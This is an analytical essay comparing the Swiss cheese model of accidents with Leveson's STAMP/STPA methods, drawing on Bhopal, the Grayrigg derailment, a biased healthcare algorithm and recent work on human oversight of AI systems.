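Leveson says users of the Swiss cheese model assume the slices are independent, and so expect several slices to make an accident very unlikely. She uses the Bhopal disaster to show how wrong this can be. The plant had a refrigeration unit to keep its dangerous chemical less reactive, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas, a flare tower to burn what the scrubber missed, and a water curtain to catch the rest. An engineer who multiplied the four systems' chances of failure would have concluded that a disaster was practically impossible.

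But demand for the product had fallen, and the company was cutting costs. It halved the maintenance and operating staff and switched off the refrigeration. The scrubber and the flare tower were out of operation for lack of maintenance. An audit two years earlier had listed the deficiencies, and nobody had corrected them.

Hopkins concedes in a footnote that barriers are often not independent, and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but adds that "this is not the fault of the model". This is a fair defence of Reason's theory. The cost cutting at Bhopal is a good example of a latent condition, and Reason's image of one swamp breeding many mosquitoes suggests that defences will share weaknesses.

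The Swiss-cheese drawing is harder to defend. Its separate slices make the defences look independent, and some users do multiply their probabilities of failure, as Radpour did for laboratory safety. Leveson is wrong about what Reason believed, but his drawing does encourage the mistake she describes. Hopkins's concession also matters, although it appears in a footnote. When the collapse of one defence brings down the others, the accident does resemble a row of falling dominoes, and the drawing gives an analyst no way to distinguish it from an accident in which the defences happened to fail together.

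### Accidents in which nothing broke

Leveson's case is most convincing for accidents in which every part worked. She says most of the accidents she now sees come from errors in the design of the whole system, although investigators often blame the operators. In her view, software cannot fail, because it does exactly what its instructions tell it to do, so any fault lies in what the engineers asked for.

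Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe a well-known case in which an AI model helped allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used the cost of each patient's past care to measure how ill the patient was. Because of inequalities in American health care, less money goes to Black patients than to others with equivalent conditions. The model therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The developers had been worried about bias, but did not notice that their choice of measure would cause it. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly could have done the same harm.

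An analyst could put this case into a Swiss cheese diagram by treating the choice of costs as a latent condition, which need not be an error in Reason's later terminology. But to recognise that choice as a hole, the analyst must already know that the programme should rank patients by need. An analyst using STPA writes down such a constraint at the start and, if the control structure covers development, checks whether the choice of training data could violate it.

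On this point the models differ more in procedure than in theory. Reason's model can accommodate the finding once somebody has made it, while Leveson's methods include steps that may lead an analyst to it. Those steps do not guarantee the finding, and Hagiwara and colleagues used STPA, one of Leveson's methods, but left the algorithm and its data outside the boundary of their analysis.

### Dekker's criticism

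Sidney Dekker, the safety researcher who recommends a "just culture", objects more broadly to picturing an organisation as a set of independent parts. Larouzee and Le Coze summarise his 2006 argument that safety staff who think this way will try to improve each part and neglect the whole.

Hopkins concentrates on Dekker's 2015 book *Safety Differently*, which traces this habit of thought to Descartes and Newton. Dekker takes Newton's third law, that every action has an equal and opposite reaction, to imply that a large effect needs an equally large cause. He argues that disasters don't follow this rule, because they can grow slowly out of small compromises in normal work. He also doubts the value of analysing past accidents, since the past does not fully determine the future, and thinks investigators who find no broken machine tend to settle for human error as the explanation.

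Hopkins answers that Newton's law is about forces. When someone fires a gun, the trigger pushes back on the finger as hard as the finger pushes on the trigger, but this doesn't determine how much harm follows. Investigators who use Reason's model also don't need to predict the future, only to find out what would have prevented the accident. They do look for the causes of errors, such as a dial too dimly lit to read.

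These replies address the physics but not slow decline. Suppose nurses skip one check on a busy night, then a few more, until after a year the routine has disappeared. An analyst can draw the missing routine as a hole, but no single omission made it, so the analyst needs something like Rasmussen's account of drift to explain how it grew.

Hopkins also defends hindsight too strongly. He accepts that it can distort judgements of blame, but calls it "a virtue, not a vice" when the purpose is prevention. With or without CAST, an investigator who knows that a patient died after a low sepsis score may recommend a lower alert threshold and overlook the harm that extra false alerts could do.

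### What Reason wanted from the model

Larouzee and Le Coze quote Reason as saying that no decisive experiment could refute his Swiss-cheese model, but that it was "never intended to be a scientific model" in that sense. He still considered it systemic. He thought that people could describe an accident correctly in several ways, and that a description's practical use mattered more than its truth.

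Larouzee and Le Coze divide the criticisms into those that call the model linear and too simple and those that call it too vague to guide an investigation. They reject most of the first group. They argue that these critics looked only at the 2000 drawing, and that a model which includes senior managers as well as front-line staff does consider the whole system. They more readily accept that the model gives investigators little guidance, though they think a more detailed one would have been harder to use.

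They also consider the critics' motives. Researchers can build a reputation by challenging an established model, and consultants can earn money by selling a replacement. Reason had commercial interests too. In the early 1990s, he and Wreathall founded a consulting company with clients such as British Airways and British Petroleum, and he worked for it part-time until he retired in 2012. Such interests don't make anyone's argument true or false, but they are a good reason to want independent tests.

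Larouzee and Le Coze want researchers to stop arguing about whether the Swiss-cheese model is linear or systemic and consider its influence on practice. This would make the model easier to test than Reason implied, because an experiment could show whether investigators who use it find the causes they need to find, even though no experiment can refute a metaphor.

### The Grayrigg derailment

Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, took the dispute beyond theory by analysing one real train crash with three methods: STAMP, Rasmussen's AcciMap, and a method the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) had adapted from Reason's model.

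ATSB investigators had used their method since 2002. It arranges "safety factors" (events or conditions that increase risk) on five levels. The lower three cover individuals and local conditions, and the upper two the organisation and the wider system. In adapting Reason's model, the ATSB replaced language that might imply blame, made it easier to include technical problems, and gave more weight to controls that prevent problems as well as those that respond to them.

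An express train derailed near Grayrigg, in north-west England, on 23 February 2007 at a set of points, the movable rails that divert trains from one track to another. One passenger died and 30 people suffered serious injuries. The bars that held the movable rails in position had failed one after another. An inspection due five days earlier should have revealed the damage. The local track manager had volunteered to do it during another inspection, partly because staff and track access were limited, but forgot to check the points. Nobody at a review meeting the next day noticed the omission, and the maintenance records wrongly showed the inspection as complete. Network Rail, the company responsible for the track, did not fully understand how to maintain such points and had no clear standard for dealing with loose fasteners.

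The table shows where three of these findings could go in each method. The entries are an illustration, not Underwood and Waterson's own.

| Finding | ATSB method | AcciMap | STAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager forgot to check the points | An individual's action | An event at staff level, with links to the shortage of staff and track access | Missing feedback on the state of the points |
| The records showed a completed inspection | A failed risk control | A link between staff and managers | False feedback, which gave managers a wrong process model |
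| Network Rail had no clear maintenance standard | An organisational issue | A decision at company level | A safety constraint that the company did not impose |

Underwood and Waterson concluded that the ATSB method, AcciMap and STAMP all apply systems thinking, which treats an accident as the result of uncontrolled relationships between parts and analyses the system as a whole. The ATSB method and AcciMap produced more compact diagrams, while STAMP expressed the ideas of systems theory more clearly. They suggest that STAMP may suit researchers better than working investigators, because of the trade-off between thoroughness and efficiency. They still consider the Swiss cheese model a reasonable choice for analysing accidents.

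The Grayrigg comparison is useful evidence against the claim that starting from Reason's model always leads to a simple chain of events. But the ATSB had already changed the model to address some criticisms, so the result supports this improved version more than the well-known Swiss-cheese diagram. Parts also broke at Grayrigg, so the comparison did not test Leveson's argument where it is strongest, in accidents where every part works.

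Underwood and Waterson also relied on the official report, whose investigators had already looked into front-line staff, managers and regulators. So neither their comparison nor Stanton's study of the Uber crash could test whether an accident model changes which facts investigators collect.

### Two positions from 2026

Kroll and colleagues think AI developers have not learned from earlier disasters, and they object to developers who treat a good benchmark score or an added filter as proof of safety. They write that safety science has moved beyond the Swiss cheese model, "in which failure is assumed to be random", by recognising that safety emerges from how the parts of a system interact. They want AI developers to recognise this too.

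Their description does not fit Reason's own account, since he wrote that mishaps are far from random. Their main evidence also fits his theory quite well. They list six problems that recur in disasters: poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant rush, suppression of bad news, the belief that safe components make a safe system, and pushing responsibility onto operators. Reason could have classed most of these as latent conditions.

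Critics who abandon the Swiss-cheese model give practical advice that is stronger than their reason for abandoning it. Suppose a company adds a second filter to catch harmful outputs that the first one misses. If the company is rushing to release its product, nobody may test either filter properly. A third filter would then add little protection, and the company would do better to give its safety staff the power to delay the release.

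Kroll and colleagues are hopeful about STAMP but do not treat it as proven for AI. They ask whether it will be as useful for AI, and whether its methods must change for software that developers specify through examples instead of written procedures. They also warn that a more detailed analysis may make people more likely to assume that a system that passes it is safe.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) keep the idea of layers in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, where they describe human oversight as "a control and safety layer". But they also explain how such a layer works. The overseer monitors the software, assesses the risk, decides what to do, intervenes, and then monitors the effect. This is the kind of control loop Leveson describes.

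They distinguish three kinds of oversight. In their example, software looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist corrects individual results as they arrive (real-time oversight). Other staff look for trends across many scans and can have the software retrained (systemic oversight). A compliance officer makes sure the hospital meets its legal and contractual duties (compliance oversight).

Gaube and colleagues also list five conditions an overseer needs to be effective. Applying these conditions to the invented sepsis ward gives a more detailed picture than a single slice labelled "nurse".

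| Condition | How the ward could fail to meet it |
|---|---|
| The relevant information is available | The screen is blank whether a score is low or missing |
| The overseer notices it | A correct alert gets lost among false ones |
| The overseer interprets it correctly | The nurse takes a blank screen to mean that the patient is well |
| The overseer is able to act | The nurse has no authority to order antibiotics |
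| The action is feasible at the time | The only doctor on call is busy on another ward |

The remedy differs by row, from a better screen to a second doctor. The framework uses the idea of a layer to describe where a person stands in the system, and the idea of a controller to explain why that person might fail. An analyst can evidently use both together.

But adding kinds of oversight does not make them independent of each other. If the hospital's records count untreated sepsis patients as healthy, the staff who look for trends and the compliance officer will both see reassuring figures. An analyst would need to check which information sources the layers share.

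Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers shared a responsibility and that each might leave it to the other. These trials suggest that the template can help people think through a design, but they did not measure whether it reduced harm. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control and turn the overseer into a scapegoat. Kroll and colleagues share this concern and cite the operator in the Uber crash as an example.

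### What would show that one method is better?

For a fair test, researchers could randomly assign independent teams to STPA or to a method based on the Swiss cheese model, with equal training and time. Each team would analyse the same AI system and list its hazards before a hospital began to use it. Later, judges who did not know which method each team had used would compare the lists with the incidents and near misses that had occurred.

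Suppose 20 separate problems came to light over two years, and the average STPA team had predicted 15 of them in a list of 200 entries, while the average Swiss cheese team had predicted 12 in a list of 60. STPA would have found 75% of the problems instead of 60%, but the hospital would have had to read about 13 entries for each real problem instead of five. The better result would depend on how serious the three extra problems were and how much time the staff had.

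The researchers would also have to compare teams that used the same method. If two STPA teams differed from each other as much as from the Swiss cheese teams, the choice of analyst would matter more than the choice of model.

Such a study would be hard to run because a hospital that saw the lists ought to fix the hazards, which might then never cause an incident. Kroll and colleagues also note that the absence of problems does not prove that a system is safe, so an entry that nobody confirms is not necessarily wrong. Researchers could avoid this by using a system whose faults have since been discovered. For instance, they could give teams the documents that existed before anyone discovered the VA's wrong drug identifiers, provided that the teams had not heard of the case. To test accident investigation, they could let teams request evidence instead of giving them a finished report, and record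 who asked about the training data or the threshold.

The comparisons of these methods on AI fall well short of this standard. Stanton's study of the Uber crash applied both kinds of method, but one team did all the analyses. Neither Hagiwara and colleagues nor Rismani and colleagues tested STPA against a method based on the Swiss cheese model. A stricter study may exist, but Kroll and colleagues still treated STAMP's value for AI as an open question in 2026 and called for research on how such methods perform in practice. For now, the case for preferring STAMP in AI rests largely on its logic and on studies by researchers who had already chosen it.
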